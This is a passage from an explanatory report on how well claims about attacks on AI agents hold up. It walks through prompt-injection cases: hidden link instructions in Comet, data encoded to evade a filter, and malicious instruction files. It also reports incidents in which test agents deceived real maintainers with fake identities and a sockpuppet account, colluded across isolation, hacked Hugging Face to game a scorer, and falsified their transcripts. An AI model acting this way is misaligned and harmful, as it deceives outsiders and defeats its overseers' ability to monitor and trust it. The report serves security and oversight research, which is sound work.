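Attackers had targeted OpenClaw itself shortly before. Its users can download add-ons, called skills, from a marketplace named ClawHub. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the firm Koi Security examined all 2,857 skills there at the start of February 2026 and found 341 malicious ones, or 12 per cent. Of these, 335 looked useful but told the user to install another program first, which was actually Atomic Stealer, malware that steals data from Macs.

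According to Secure Blink (2026), the first malicious skills appeared between 27 and 29 January, and OpenClaw's creator responded to Koi's findings by letting users report suspicious skills. Other firms found much the same. Unit 42 (2026) writes that Bitdefender classed about 17 per cent of the skills it had analysed as malicious, and that Trend Micro separately confirmed that some skills spread Atomic Stealer. Bitdefender examined a different set of skills, so the two percentages don't contradict each other. All these firms sell protection, but anyone could download the skills and check, so inventing the findings would have been risky.

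None of the three firms' counts measures how many people lost data. A user who picked five skills at random from Koi's list would have had a 47 per cent chance of getting at least one malicious skill, but people don't choose at random, and a newly uploaded skill may have no users. Since 335 of the 341 malicious skills belonged to one campaign, a small group could have uploaded nearly all of them.

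This case also doesn't clearly count as a warning that came true. Koi was reporting attacks already under way, which is more useful than a forecast but doesn't show that anyone had foreseen them. The case does support a general concern about agents. Unit 42 explains that a skill runs with all of the agent's authority, so installing a malicious one gives the attacker complete control over whatever the agent can do.

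But the main campaign tricked people into following false installation instructions, which required neither that authority nor any weakness in a language model. This kind of attack is older than AI assistants. The campaign is good evidence that criminals target the users of popular agents, but we can't infer much from it about how often criminals use indirect prompt injection.

### Test agents that attacked real people

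The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had its own incident in July 2026. It happened during a hacking exercise in which agents had to find their way through a simulated network. AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models, and in 10 of the runs, agents took unauthorised actions on the live internet. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

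In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It had searched GitHub for keywords related to its task and apparently mistook the project for part of the exercise, according to a diagram from AISI's technical report reproduced in *Incident Report* (Willison, 2026). The agent proposed a change to the project, wrote to the maintainers under invented names, and set up a second account to vouch for its own code. After someone warned publicly that the change contained malware, the agent planned to have the second account reply a few minutes after the first, so that the support would look independent.

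A human maintainer refused the change. A suspicious member of the public opened the code in an isolated environment, and the agent briefly gained access to that environment. AISI's investigation found no resulting real-world harm. AISI's security team noticed the activity on 28 July, three days after it began, because data was leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The team stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.

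Irregular's MegaCorp agents had broken rules only in a simulated company. The AISI incident supports Irregular's warning in one important respect, because agents deceived real people although nobody had told them to. AISI also published the number of runs and the names of the models involved, which Irregular had left out. AISI had no obvious reason to invent an incident that exposed weaknesses in its own precautions, although the discovery also helps to show why such an institute is needed.

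MegaCorp's agents may have broken rules because their tasks had no legitimate solution. An impossible task may make such behaviour more likely, but it can't be the whole explanation. AISI reports that agents misbehaved even in runs where they had everything they needed to solve the exercise properly. In other runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the exercise within the permitted scope.

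The conditions were far from ordinary use, however:

- The task was hacking, whereas most people ask an agent to do things like book a flight or tidy a spreadsheet.
- AISI had deliberately given the agents open access to the internet.
- It had also switched off the developers' classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous requests and behaviour.
- Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone.

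AISI says the models are not commercially available in this configuration, and that it has no clear indication of similar activity outside tests. Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents set up this way attacked real targets. He is right about the attacks, since an agent told to hack and given access to the whole internet may well hack the wrong target. The invented reviewer is harder to explain as a predictable result of the set-up, and AISI writes that it had not anticipated behaviour of this extent and severity.

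AISI is also unsure whether the agent knew it was dealing with real people. If it thought the maintainers were part of the exercise, it was dangerously confused about where the exercise ended, and the incident doesn't show that it was willing to deceive people it knew were real. That difference matters a great deal for predicting what an office agent would do, though it would hardly matter to the maintainer who received the messages.

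The count of 10 in 122 shouldn't be used as a failure rate, even for agents under these conditions, because the results varied by model and the runs were not independent. The two actions by GPT-5.6 Sol came from one of its 35 runs, so the other nine runs with misbehaviour must have been Mythos 5's, which is 21 per cent of its 43. The remaining five models misbehaved in none of their 44 runs. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same exercise, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Several of the nine runs may therefore have had a single origin. AISI announced that METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, would carry out an independent review.

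### PromptLock: a laboratory prototype on the loose

Two well-known false alarms concern criminals who use AI, not attacks on AI assistants, but they still show how a prototype or a loose definition can lead to a false warning.

In late August 2025, the security company ESET (2025) announced the first known AI-powered ransomware, which it named PromptLock. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment for unlocking them. PromptLock contained prewritten requests for a language model, which wrote small programs on the spot to search the victim's files, copy some of them and encrypt them. ESET had found samples on VirusTotal, a website where people upload suspicious files for analysis.

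PromptLock was a research prototype from New York University. Md Raz, a doctoral candidate, and his colleagues built it to show that a language model could carry out a complete ransomware attack. According to NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*, ESET learned of the prototype's origin two days after ESET's announcement. A university spokesperson told Tom's Hardware that ESET's researchers had picked up the sample from VirusTotal by mistake (*AI-powered PromptLocker ransomware is just an NYU research project*).

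ESET said from the start that it had not seen PromptLock in actual attacks and thought it was a proof of concept or unfinished work. But the headline and the name made a stronger impression, and ESET also called the threat "very real" in its press release (2025). Tom's Hardware then wrongly reported that ESET had claimed to find the ransomware "in the wild".

On 3 September, ESET acknowledged the university's work but said its own findings "remain valid" because the samples were still the first known case of AI-powered ransomware. This is defensible if "ransomware" means any program with the right functions, but most readers would take it to mean something that criminals use. According to NYU Tandon's *The crazy, true story behind the first AI-powered ransomware*, the program doesn't work outside a laboratory.

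The broader prediction has since proved more accurate than the original alarm. NYU Tandon's *Google Uncovers Malware Using LLMs to Operate and Evade Detection* reports that Google's analysts have observed malware in real use that relies on language models. This makes Raz's concern look reasonable, although his prototype was not itself an attack.

### "AI drives 80% of the ransomware attacks"

The second false alarm was the claim that "AI drives 80% of the ransomware attacks", which appeared in the executive summary of *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025). Two of the paper's four authors worked at MIT's business school and two at Safe Security, a security vendor. The paper examined 2,811 ransomware attacks from 2023 and 2024 and linked 2,272 of them, or 80.83 per cent, to criminal groups that use AI. That is a different claim, because a group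 that uses AI may have used it only to correct the spelling in a ransom note.

The figure depends entirely on how the researchers classified eight groups. The attacks they list for these eight add up to exactly 2,272, including 815 for LockBit and 548 for RansomHub. If the researchers misclassified just those two, the share falls to 32 per cent.

The researchers' evidence for the classification was weak. For four of the groups, including LockBit and RansomHub, they cite CISA advisories, none of which mentions AI, according to Gooding (2025). For a fifth group, Akira, they cite a page predicting that it would start AI-driven attacks in 2025, after the period they studied. Without the first four groups, the share would be 20 per cent, but the true share can't be worked out from these data because they record which gang carried out an attack, not whether it used AI.

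There are other signs of carelessness. The numbers for two groups, BlackBasta and ALPHV, are swapped between the text and the table. The researchers also cite WannaCry and NotPetya as AI-powered attacks, although both date from 2017 and spread by ordinary means.

The paper is dated April 2025. In September, Sivesind (2025) wrote in *When Ransomware Meets AI* that 80.83 per cent of the attacks "were powered by artificial intelligence" and that the statistic "isn't theoretical". In the autumn, the security researcher Kevin Beaumont publicly criticised the paper, writing that firms that respond to break-ins keep finding the classic causes, such as stolen passwords and devices missing the latest security updates (quoted in Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study*). TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* reported that MIT Sloan then withdrew the paper, and Techzine reported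 that it gave the accompanying blog post a more neutral title.

The withdrawal removes the evidence for the figure, but it doesn't show that ransomware gangs avoid AI. Beaumont's argument is mainly about how criminals first get into a network, not whether they use a chatbot at some point in the attack.

### Perplexity against LayerX and SquareX

In the disputed cases, two security firms disagreed with Perplexity, which makes the AI browser Comet. Comet's assistant can read the user's mail and calendar and act on web pages.

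The first dispute is now largely resolved. LayerX told Perplexity on 27 August 2025 that an attacker could hide instructions in a link's address. When the user clicked the link, Comet treated the instructions as the user's own request, collected data from its memory or from connected services such as Gmail, and sent the data to the attacker. Comet had a safeguard against sending sensitive data out, but LayerX got past it by having the assistant encode the data first. Perplexity replied that it saw no security impact and marked the report "Not Applicable".

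When LayerX published its findings in October, Perplexity gave a different account. A spokesperson told Perrigo (2025), in *Why AI Browsers Like Perplexity’s Comet Could Make the Web Riskier*, that LayerX's report was poorly worded, that LayerX had not answered requests for clarification, and that Perplexity had "later identified the issue independently and patched it". However, according to Security Boulevard's *Report Details Security Weakness in Comet AI Browser from Perplexity* (2025), Perplexity considered fixing the weakness beyond its control.

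Those two accounts can hardly both be true, but according to either one, there was a weakness. It is still disputed who deserves the credit and who was to blame for the delay. The mechanism is also believable because Varonis later found a similar weakness in Microsoft's Copilot. Perplexity says nobody exploited the flaw, while Security Boulevard called this unclear. LayerX, which sells a tool that scans for malicious web addresses, named no victim.

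The dispute with SquareX is more fundamental. On 19 November 2025 SquareX, which sells browser security, reported finding two built-in extensions in Comet that users could neither see nor switch off. One could use a little-documented function to run commands on the user's computer, which ordinary browsers deliberately prevent. SquareX showed a video in which this function started ransomware.

Perplexity called SquareX's work "fake security research" in its reply to SecurityWeek's *SquareX and Perplexity Quarrel Over Alleged Comet Browser Vulnerability* and "entirely false" in its reply to TechRadar's *Perplexity responds to Comet browser vulnerability claims, argues "fake news"*. It mainly objected that the attack in the video relied on a person carrying out steps manually. SquareX's researchers had turned on developer mode and installed a malicious extension that posed as one of Comet's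 own. Someone who can do that on your computer, or talk you into doing it, already has considerable control over it.

SquareX replied that this had only been a convenient way to show what the function could do. It told Help Net Security (*Security gap in Perplexity’s Comet browser exposed users to system-level attacks*, 2025) that an attacker would more likely exploit a flaw in Perplexity's website or intercept the connection to it, but SquareX didn't demonstrate either method. Lionel Litty of Menlo Security, another browser security firm, told Security Buzz (*Hidden API Sparks Fears Over AI Browser Security*) that the attack required "clearing a significant bar".

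The two companies also contradict each other on simple facts. Perplexity says users must agree before Comet sets up local programs of this kind, and must confirm later commands. SquareX says that its researchers never saw a request for permission, and that three outside researchers had repeated the attack. SquareX also says it reported the flaw on 4 November and heard nothing, while Perplexity says that it received a link to a document it couldn't open, and that SquareX ignored its request for access.

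After publication, Perplexity disabled the function without announcing it, which SquareX took as a vindication. Perplexity said it acted out of an "abundance of caution", since the publicity would encourage people to try attacks of their own. That is a sensible reason to change a product even if the research is poor, so the change doesn't settle who was right. The claim is also harder to check now, because anyone who tries SquareX's demonstration on an updated Comet gets only a message that the function is off.

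Each side seems to be right about a different claim. Perplexity has confirmed that the function existed, describing it as the way Comet runs local programs. It is reasonable to object to such a powerful hidden function, because a break-in at Perplexity could then put every user's computer at risk. But SquareX's website misleadingly says that the ransomware ran "without any user consent", when the researchers had installed the malicious extension themselves. On the five-level scale, SquareX showed that somebody who had already got past other defences could misuse the function, but not that an outsider could reach ordinary users.

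### What separated these cases

Commercial interest doesn't explain which warnings held up. Koi Security is a security business, yet its findings agreed with those of other firms. The ransomware paper came out under MIT's name, though two of its co-authors were from a vendor. The paper's statistic failed because nobody had observed what it was supposed to count.

The warnings that held up best concerned things that other people could inspect. Khan named the settings that made Cline vulnerable, and they were in a public repository. The malicious skills were in a public marketplace. AISI's evidence is less open, but GitHub confirmed that some of the agents' actions had broken its rules. People could also inspect PromptLock, and they correctly identified what the program did. The alarm was wrong about who had written it and why, which inspection couldn't show.

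A warning can be precise and correct even if no attack follows, as with EchoLeak. EchoLeak and the flaw in Cline both stayed open for weeks or months after they were first reported, but Microsoft closed EchoLeak before outsiders knew about it. Cline's settings were publicly visible the whole time, tools for the attack were freely available, and Cline left a stolen credential active after fixing the flaw. These circumstances explain the attack on Cline better than the severity of the flaw does.

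Counting three warnings that came true against two false alarms would not give a reliable success rate, because these cases are famous for what happened afterwards. Suppose researchers publish 1,000 warnings in a year, of which attackers act on 10 and the researchers have to withdraw 5. If the press follows up only those 15, two-thirds of the warnings that readers hear about again will have come true, although the real share is 1 per cent. Of the other 985, some were exaggerated, some described real flaws that no criminal exploited, and some led to a repair in time.

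Researchers could get a fairer rate by listing every warning published in, say, one month, including those no newspaper covered, and checking a year later what became of each. They would need a separate category for flaws the maker fixed before anyone could use them. If Cline had acted on Khan's report on 1 January, there would probably have been no tampered release, but his warning would still have been correct.

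## What would independent verification require?

SquareX said that three outside researchers had repeated its attack on the Comet browser. If so, they confirmed that the attack was possible, but we still wouldn't know how often it works against ordinary users or whether a criminal has ever tried it. People call checking any of these three things "verification", but each check requires different access and usually a different person.

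| Task | Who can do it | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm that the flaw exists | Any competent tester, or the maker | The product and an exact description of the attack |
| Measure how often the attack works | A tester with time and money | The same version and settings, and permission to make many attempts |
| Find out whether anyone has used it | The provider, or an investigator with access to the provider's records | Logs from real systems |

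### Confirming that a flaw exists

Confirming that an attack can work takes the least effort, because one success is enough. When the relevant settings are public, as Cline's were, a tester can check much of a claim just by reading them. But most assistants run on their maker's servers, where an outsider can see only the inputs and outputs.

Testers who work with the developers can see much more. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes two authorised attempts by IBM researchers to break into commercial agent products in 2025. For one product, an assistant that diagnoses and repairs software bugs, the researchers received the code, a diagram of the infrastructure and a separate copy to attack. They write that a determined outsider could have worked out similar information, but that having the code made the analysis faster.

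Permission probably mattered more than the code. After gaining access, the researchers looked around and found that the assistant's server could reach stored copies of other customers' software projects. An outsider who did the same on the live service would have been breaking in. But the accounts of the two tests identify the products only by what they do, so nobody else can repeat the work.

### Measuring how often the attack works

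To measure a rate, a tester has to keep a record that would let a stranger run the same test. To check the attack on Postbox, the fictional mail assistant, she should note the date and the versions of the product and the model, because the maker may replace either without telling her. She also needs to note the account's settings and permissions, including whether the confirmation box was switched on.

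She should keep full logs of the user's request, the planted text, whatever the assistant retrieved and every action it took, so that another person can judge whether Postbox forwarded a contract because of the planted message or because the user's request was ambiguous. Irregular printed only excerpts from its MegaCorp transcripts, so readers can't make that kind of judgement about them.

The record has to include every attempt, even those with wordings the researcher later dropped. Suppose she tries 20 wordings ten times each, and each has a true success rate of 10 per cent. There is a 77 per cent chance that at least one wording will succeed three or more times. If she reports only that one, she will publish a rate at least three times too high. She can avoid this by choosing a wording first and then measuring it in new runs.

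She also has to decide beforehand what counts as success. If Postbox sends the contract in 10 of 200 runs and leaves it in an unsent draft in another 30, the success rate is 5 per cent if only sent contracts count and 20 per cent if drafts count too. If she chooses the definition after seeing the results, she will be tempted to choose the one that gives the more striking number.

A control run shows how much of the result is due to the attack. The tester uses the same mailbox and the same request, but replaces the planted message with a harmless one. If Postbox forwards the contract in 12 of 200 runs with the attack and in 9 of 200 without it, most of the apparent hijackings are ordinary mistakes. For an agent that breaks rules without an attacker, the control would be a run with neutral instructions, which Irregular's report lacked.

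All this material makes a result easier to check, but some of it would also help criminals. The tester can give the exact attack text to a trusted party, such as a university group or a government institute, which repeats the test and publishes only the counts and conditions. Readers then have to trust that party, but it isn't the firm that made the claim.

### A test of seven AI browsers

*Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (Roesner and Kohlbrenner, 2026) comes closer to meeting these requirements than most of the demonstrations in earlier sections. In late January and early February 2026, the two University of Washington researchers tested seven AI browsers: Brave Leo AI, ChatGPT Atlas, Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome, Edge with Copilot, Firefox AI Mode and Perplexity Comet.

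The question was how browsers with AI agents treat the same-origin policy, a rule that browsers have enforced since the 1990s. It prevents a page from one website from reading or changing a page from another, even when one is embedded in the other. An advertisement inside a webmail page therefore can't read the mail. But if the browser's agent can read both, a malicious advertisement could try to make the agent copy the mail into a form.

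The researchers built simple test pages. A woman named Alice says she likes cats on the outer page and horses on a page embedded in it. They asked each agent which animals Alice likes. An agent that mentioned horses must have read the embedded page. They ran the test with an embedded page from the same website and again with an identical page from a different one. This is a good control, because an agent that could read embedded pages but followed the policy would mention horses only in the first case.

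No agent behaved that way. Gemini, Claude, Comet and Atlas in Agent Mode (which lets it act for the user) read the embedded page in both cases. Atlas without Agent Mode and the agents in Brave, Edge and Firefox did not read it in either case. Claude and Atlas in Agent Mode could also read passwords that the screen showed only as dots.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner completed a data theft only against Atlas in Agent Mode. Instructions on one page made the agent summarise content from another website and enter the summary in a form that submitted itself. For Gemini, Claude and Comet, they showed that the agent could read across websites and act on a page, which are the preconditions for such an attack. But all three refused to obey a test page's instructions, even though the researchers, playing the user, had asked them to do whatever the page said. A more skilful attacker might succeed, and the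 researchers say they weren't trying to develop sophisticated injections.

On this reference's scale, the study shows that data theft was possible in Atlas, but it gives no success rate for any browser. The researchers recorded a behaviour as present if they saw it once, and after a refusal they tried at least three more times. This is a sensible way to find out what an agent can do, but repeated refusals are weaker evidence that it can't do something, since an agent that complies half the time would still refuse four times in a row about 6 per cent of the time. The researchers also switched on a setting that lets Claude act without asking, so their results for Claude may not apply to users who leave it off.

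Others can repeat the study because Roesner and Kohlbrenner published their prompts and test pages, and a tester needs only two web domains to host the pages. Rerunning the tests is also the best way to address a possible concern about funding, since Microsoft supported the research with gifts and its Edge browser was among those found to be less risky. The paper also reports an unflattering result for Edge, whose agent was the only one to read open tabs from different websites freely.

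However, someone who repeats the tests may be using different versions of the products. The paper describes each browser's version only as the latest stable one at the time, and some products changed during the study. Google added a feature that let Gemini type into web pages, which it could not do in earlier trials. Atlas without Agent Mode sometimes included embedded content in its summaries in early trials but later consistently left it out. A second team that gets a different result may not be able to tell whether the first team made a mistake or the product changed.

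The researchers' paper recommends that users avoid AI browsers for now, while the Roesner and Kohlbrenner FAQ page recommends caution and singles out Claude for Chrome. In a University of Washington release, Kohlbrenner says browser agents "aren't ready for the public". The stronger advice assumes that attackers will eventually get past each agent's defences. That is plausible, because contestants in Gray Swan's competition broke every model at least once, but the browser study didn't test it.

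### Why a patch, a bounty or a rejection isn't verification

Roesner and Kohlbrenner informed all seven makers more than 60 days before publication. Brave, Google and Microsoft sent responses that the researchers call thoughtful. OpenAI declined the report because the researchers did not have a full end-to-end prompt injection attack. According to the university's release, Perplexity also declined it, and Anthropic and Firefox did not respond.

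OpenAI's reply shows that a rejection may not settle whether a reported weakness exists. The paper calls the theft from Atlas a "full proof-of-concept attack", but also says that the injection was simplified. OpenAI could reasonably want to see an attack that works when a user makes an ordinary request. But in the reason it gave, OpenAI didn't dispute that Atlas reads embedded pages from other websites, the design weakness the researchers had reported.

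Makers decide for themselves what counts as a flaw. When Eykholt and colleagues asked about safeguards, the developers of the bug-fixing assistant replied that a user who sends a bug report to the agent is "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent". By that standard, an attacker who hides instructions in the bug report hasn't bypassed the user's consent, so the maker could reject an accurate account of the attack. Perplexity marked LayerX's report "Not Applicable" and later said it had fixed the issue.

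A patch is usually better evidence than a rejection, because makers have little reason to admit to a flaw that doesn't exist. But a maker can change a product as a precaution, as Perplexity says it did with the function SquareX had criticised. Even a patch for a confirmed flaw doesn't show how often the attack worked, and outsiders can't tell from the announcement whether the patch stops the attack in general or only the wording in the report.

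Each company sets its own bounty prices and decides which kinds of flaw qualify. Microsoft paid Zenity about seven times as much as OpenAI did, but this doesn't mean the flaw in Microsoft's product was seven times as dangerous.

In all these cases, the maker is judging its own product. Its admissions are credible because they go against its own interest, but its denials need support from someone else. So Microsoft's confirmation that EchoLeak existed is stronger evidence than its statement that no customers were affected.

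### Finding out whether anyone used the attack

A tester who repeats an attack on her own account doesn't learn whether criminals have used it on anyone else's. The evidence is in other people's mailboxes and the provider's logs, which outsiders normally have no right to see. Sometimes an attacker leaves public traces, as with the tampered version of Cline, or a victim notices something in its own records. But an attack like EchoLeak leaves the victim almost nothing to notice, so only the provider, or an investigator with access to the provider's telemetry, can determine whether it has been used.

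A provider's statement that it found no attacks is only as reliable as its search. An investigator could test that search by sending harmless copies of the attack to her own accounts without telling the search team. If the team found only 14 of the 20 copies, the search would be missing about 30 per cent even of the attacks it was designed to find.

Old tests can serve the same purpose. Aim's researchers attacked Copilot repeatedly before they told Microsoft about EchoLeak, so any logs Microsoft kept from that period should include their attempts. Microsoft could have made its assurance to customers considerably stronger by stating that its search had found Aim's tests and no other attacks.

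### The outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is a rare case in which a company let outsiders examine such records. OpenAI was testing agents on hacking tasks in an exercise called ExploitGym. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 then attacked Hugging Face. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents mainly seem to have been looking for information about the exercise's automatic scorer so they could trick it.

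The attack had a real victim, so the investigators already knew it had happened. They had to find out how the agents behaved and why. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another organisation that studies AI safety, worked at OpenAI for six days over three visits. They received about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and a copy of the message board with more than 70,000 messages and files. They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

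The investigators couldn't search OpenAI's systems and had to ask for data. At first they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To estimate how much was missing, they drew 100 random messages from the board, identified 15 about the Hugging Face attack, and looked in the transcripts for the agents that had written them. They found only three of the 15. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30 per cent of the activity.

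OpenAI then provided almost 1,200 transcripts chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. The investigators already had some of these. This time they traced 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to an agent in their collection. With the additional data, they discovered on their third visit that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. If METR had published after the first two days, as originally planned, its report would have left this out.

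The check worked because METR could compare two records of the same events, though both came from OpenAI. Hugging Face, the victim, provides some confirmation, since its own account agrees with METR's on when the agents lost access.

| Question | What METR and Redwood could establish |
|---|---|
| Did the agents cooperate? | Yes, from the messages and the agents' reasoning |
| Were the records complete? | Nearly, though many transcripts lacked short stretches |
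| Had agents altered the records? | At least 96 transcripts contained falsified results, all apparently small tests. METR can't rule out subtler changes |
| Would the main model do it again? | No answer, because OpenAI had withdrawn the model |
| How far did the break-in reach, and would OpenAI's remedies work? | Outside the agreed scope |
| How did training lead to this behaviour? | Outside the agreed scope |

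About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on an internal OpenAI research model. METR thinks impossible tasks contributed to the misbehaviour, since ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks can't be solved as intended. The agents' reasoning supports this explanation. A direct test would have given the same model only solvable tasks and counted how often it still cheated. However, OpenAI says it deactivated the model after the incident and restricted access to it, even for its own researchers, an understandable precaution that made such a controlled experiment impossible.

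The investigators also couldn't read all the evidence, because many transcripts were millions of tokens long. They left most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5 per cent or so of the attackers. METR found errors in this analysis and expects it missed others. In one transcript, an agent had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code as a routine test, and the analysing agent didn't make clear that this was deceptive. METR saw no sign that the analysing agents had lied, but isn't confident it would have noticed.

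OpenAI also had a good deal of control over the report. It set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the later part of the attack on OpenAI's own systems. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives a narrower period, 7 to 13 July, and METR says that virtually all of the transcripts it reviewed date from 7 July or later. OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information. METR states that these cuts removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where it notes otherwise in the report.

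METR also acknowledges that it needs good relations with AI companies and didn't want to discourage them from inviting investigators in future. It says these concerns affected judgement calls during drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. A commenter on the LessWrong copy, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, blamed OpenAI for demanding very restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted "NTSB-level access and editorial independence", referring to the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

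The criticism fairly describes what independent investigation should eventually look like. But OpenAI did invite METR back twice when the investigators pointed out gaps, and METR published the limits of its evidence in enough detail for readers to judge them. METR's findings about the agents' cooperation and cheating deserve considerable trust. Its report doesn't endorse OpenAI's own account, which METR didn't see before publication and didn't try to confirm. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* names the security firm CrowdStrike as one of the advisers OpenAI engaged to validate key findings.

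### Obstacles and proposed remedies

The browser study and the Hugging Face investigation both ran into the problem that AI products change. Makers update hosted models without notice, and a successful repair removes the vulnerability a tester would want to measure. Nobody outside Microsoft can now find out how often EchoLeak worked. This is less of a problem for models whose weights anyone can download, because testers can keep old copies. Makers of hosted products could preserve the vulnerable version in an isolated environment for approved testers.

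Testers also face legal risk. A product's terms of service may forbid attempts to get around its safeguards, and a tester who ignores them could lose the account or be sued. Hardly anyone pays for replication, and academics gain more recognition from a new attack than from confirming an old one. A startup wins few customers by confirming a competitor's findings. Most university groups could not afford the $400,000 of computing that METR used in six days.

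In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, published in 2025, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed three changes to how outsiders report flaws in AI systems:

- Researchers would use a standard report form and follow agreed rules of conduct, so that makers could reproduce and sort reports more easily.
- Makers would run disclosure programmes that cover many kinds of flaw and give researchers a legal safe harbour.
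- A shared system would pass each report to all the companies that the flaw might affect.

A safe harbour is a promise not to take legal action against researchers who test in good faith and follow the rules. It would make the first two tasks much less risky but would help little with the third, because permission to attack a product doesn't include permission to read the provider's logs. One company's promise also doesn't bind others, which matters for assistants that connect to several companies' services.

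Some security conferences already offer artifact review, in which volunteers examine the code and data behind an accepted paper and try to run the code. Roesner and Kohlbrenner's test pages would suit such a review. A review could also catch simple errors, such as Reddy and Gujral's reference to tests they had not run. But for a hosted assistant, a successful review would confirm only that the attack worked on the day the reviewer tried it.

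Government institutes can provide money and access that volunteers lack. CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute have published attack success rates, and the British institute has tested models with the developers' filters switched off, which ordinary customers can't do. Those results came from exercises and simulated software, so they don't measure how many real attacks users face. Government testers can also make mistakes, as the British institute's incident in July 2026 showed.

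METR wants investigations like the one at OpenAI to become routine. It proposes that AI companies keep systematic records of incidents and investigate the most serious ones in depth, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Independent researchers would ideally do this work, or at least review it. The proposal concerns agents that misbehave on their own, but the same arrangement could help establish whether criminals have used a flaw like EchoLeak.

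If such investigations remain voluntary, companies can refuse them or set the terms, and investigators who hope to be invited again have a reason to soften their criticism. The LessWrong commenter suggested considering a law requiring companies to submit to an investigation when an incident is serious enough. Such a law would also have to specify which logs companies must keep and for how long, because investigators can't examine deleted records.

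## How can a reader weigh a new claim?

A reader without a laboratory can't measure a success rate or search a provider's logs. But much of the exaggeration around attacks is in how people describe them, and half an hour of careful reading will often expose it. The following order works well:

1. Find the first-hand report, written by the people who ran the attack.
2. Write down the exact claim, including the product, its version and what the attack did.
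3. Decide which of the five levels the evidence supports: possible, repeatable, reachable, used or harmful.
4. List everything the attacker and the victim have to do.
5. Look for a success rate and the number of attempts behind it.
6. Read the maker's reply.
7. Check whether the maker has fixed the flaw, and how old that information is.
8. Note who gains if people believe the claim.

Forever Security's report of 29 October 2026 is a good exercise because it covers five coding assistants, and the answers differ between them.

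### One headline, five claims

Each of the five assistants includes a small browser in which the agent can preview a project. Gal Weizman of Forever tested whether these browsers enforce three rules that ordinary browsers do: a web page can't run commands on the computer, a file opened from the disk can't read the user's other files, and only the browser itself controls what the address bar shows. Each product failed to enforce one of the rules, according to Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex*. The article summarizes Forever's technical write-up and adds comments from Weizman. Summaries tend to drop versions, settings and failed attempts, so the write-up is also worth reading before making an important decision.

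"Broke the browsers" is too vague to assess. The exact claims are quite different from one another.

| Product | What the attack did | What the developer had to do | Fixed by 29 October? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Ran a command on the computer | Open a web page and press Enter to approve the agent's request | Yes, on 1 October |
| GitHub Copilot | Showed a false address above a fake login form | Open a web page and, to lose anything, type in a password | Yes, on 13 October |
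| Codex | Read files anywhere on the disk | Trust the project and click a link | No |
| VS Code | Read files anywhere on the disk | Trust the project and click a link | No |
| Claude Desktop | Read files anywhere on the disk | Trust the project and click a link | Apparently, since the article lists only Codex and VS Code as open |

In the file-reading attack, the attacker must first get a prepared project onto the developer's machine. Forever disguised its project as a dull financial report. The developer then trusts the folder, asks the assistant to set the project up, and clicks a link the assistant offers. The developer sees nothing happen after that, but when Forever tested the attack on its own machine, the linked page collected login keys and tokens and sent them out. Help Net Security writes that a developer can lose such credentials "with one click", which is true of the last step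 but omits the decision to trust the project.

The decision whether to trust a project may not be much of an obstacle. Weizman says an assistant is unusable in an untrusted project, "so everyone just hits 'Trust'". This is plausible, since developers often try out strangers' code, but he doesn't say how many users click "Trust".

The evidence supports the claim that these attacks are possible against all five products. It is strongest for Cursor and Copilot, whose makers changed them. GitHub fixed Copilot before Forever filed a report, so it must have learned of the problem some other way. The article names no developer who lost data to any of these attacks. It usefully notes that the Cursor attack depends on the model and doesn't always work, but it gives no success rates for any of the attacks. The file-reading attacks probably vary less, because ordinary program code carries out the remaining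 steps once the page is open.

### What better evidence would look like

Forever had published a stronger case a week earlier. Mynavi News' *CodexとClaude Codeに攻撃の恐れ、悪意ある指示ファイルで不正コード実行* (2026) dates that report to 22 October. The report concerns instruction files, which developers put in a project folder to tell a coding agent how to work there. Forever's software had stopped a customer's agent from following an instruction file in the Downloads folder that told it to install a malicious package. Codex ran the malware in more than 90 per cent of the researchers' attempts with that file. Claude Code was harder to fool and followed a different file, written by the researchers, about half the time, according to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026).

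Forever also had figures on whether ordinary users were exposed. Clubic's *Codex et Claude Code peuvent être piégés par un fichier* reports that half of Forever's customers at least sometimes started an agent in the Downloads folder, and that Claude Code had started there more than 1,300 times. The browser report would have been much more informative with a similar count of how often developers trust unfamiliar projects.

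The customer's case reaches "used" for only part of the attack, because nobody knows how the file got into the folder. The researchers assume a website put it there, according to TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware*. A website can do this without the user clicking anything, but that doesn't show it happened in this case.

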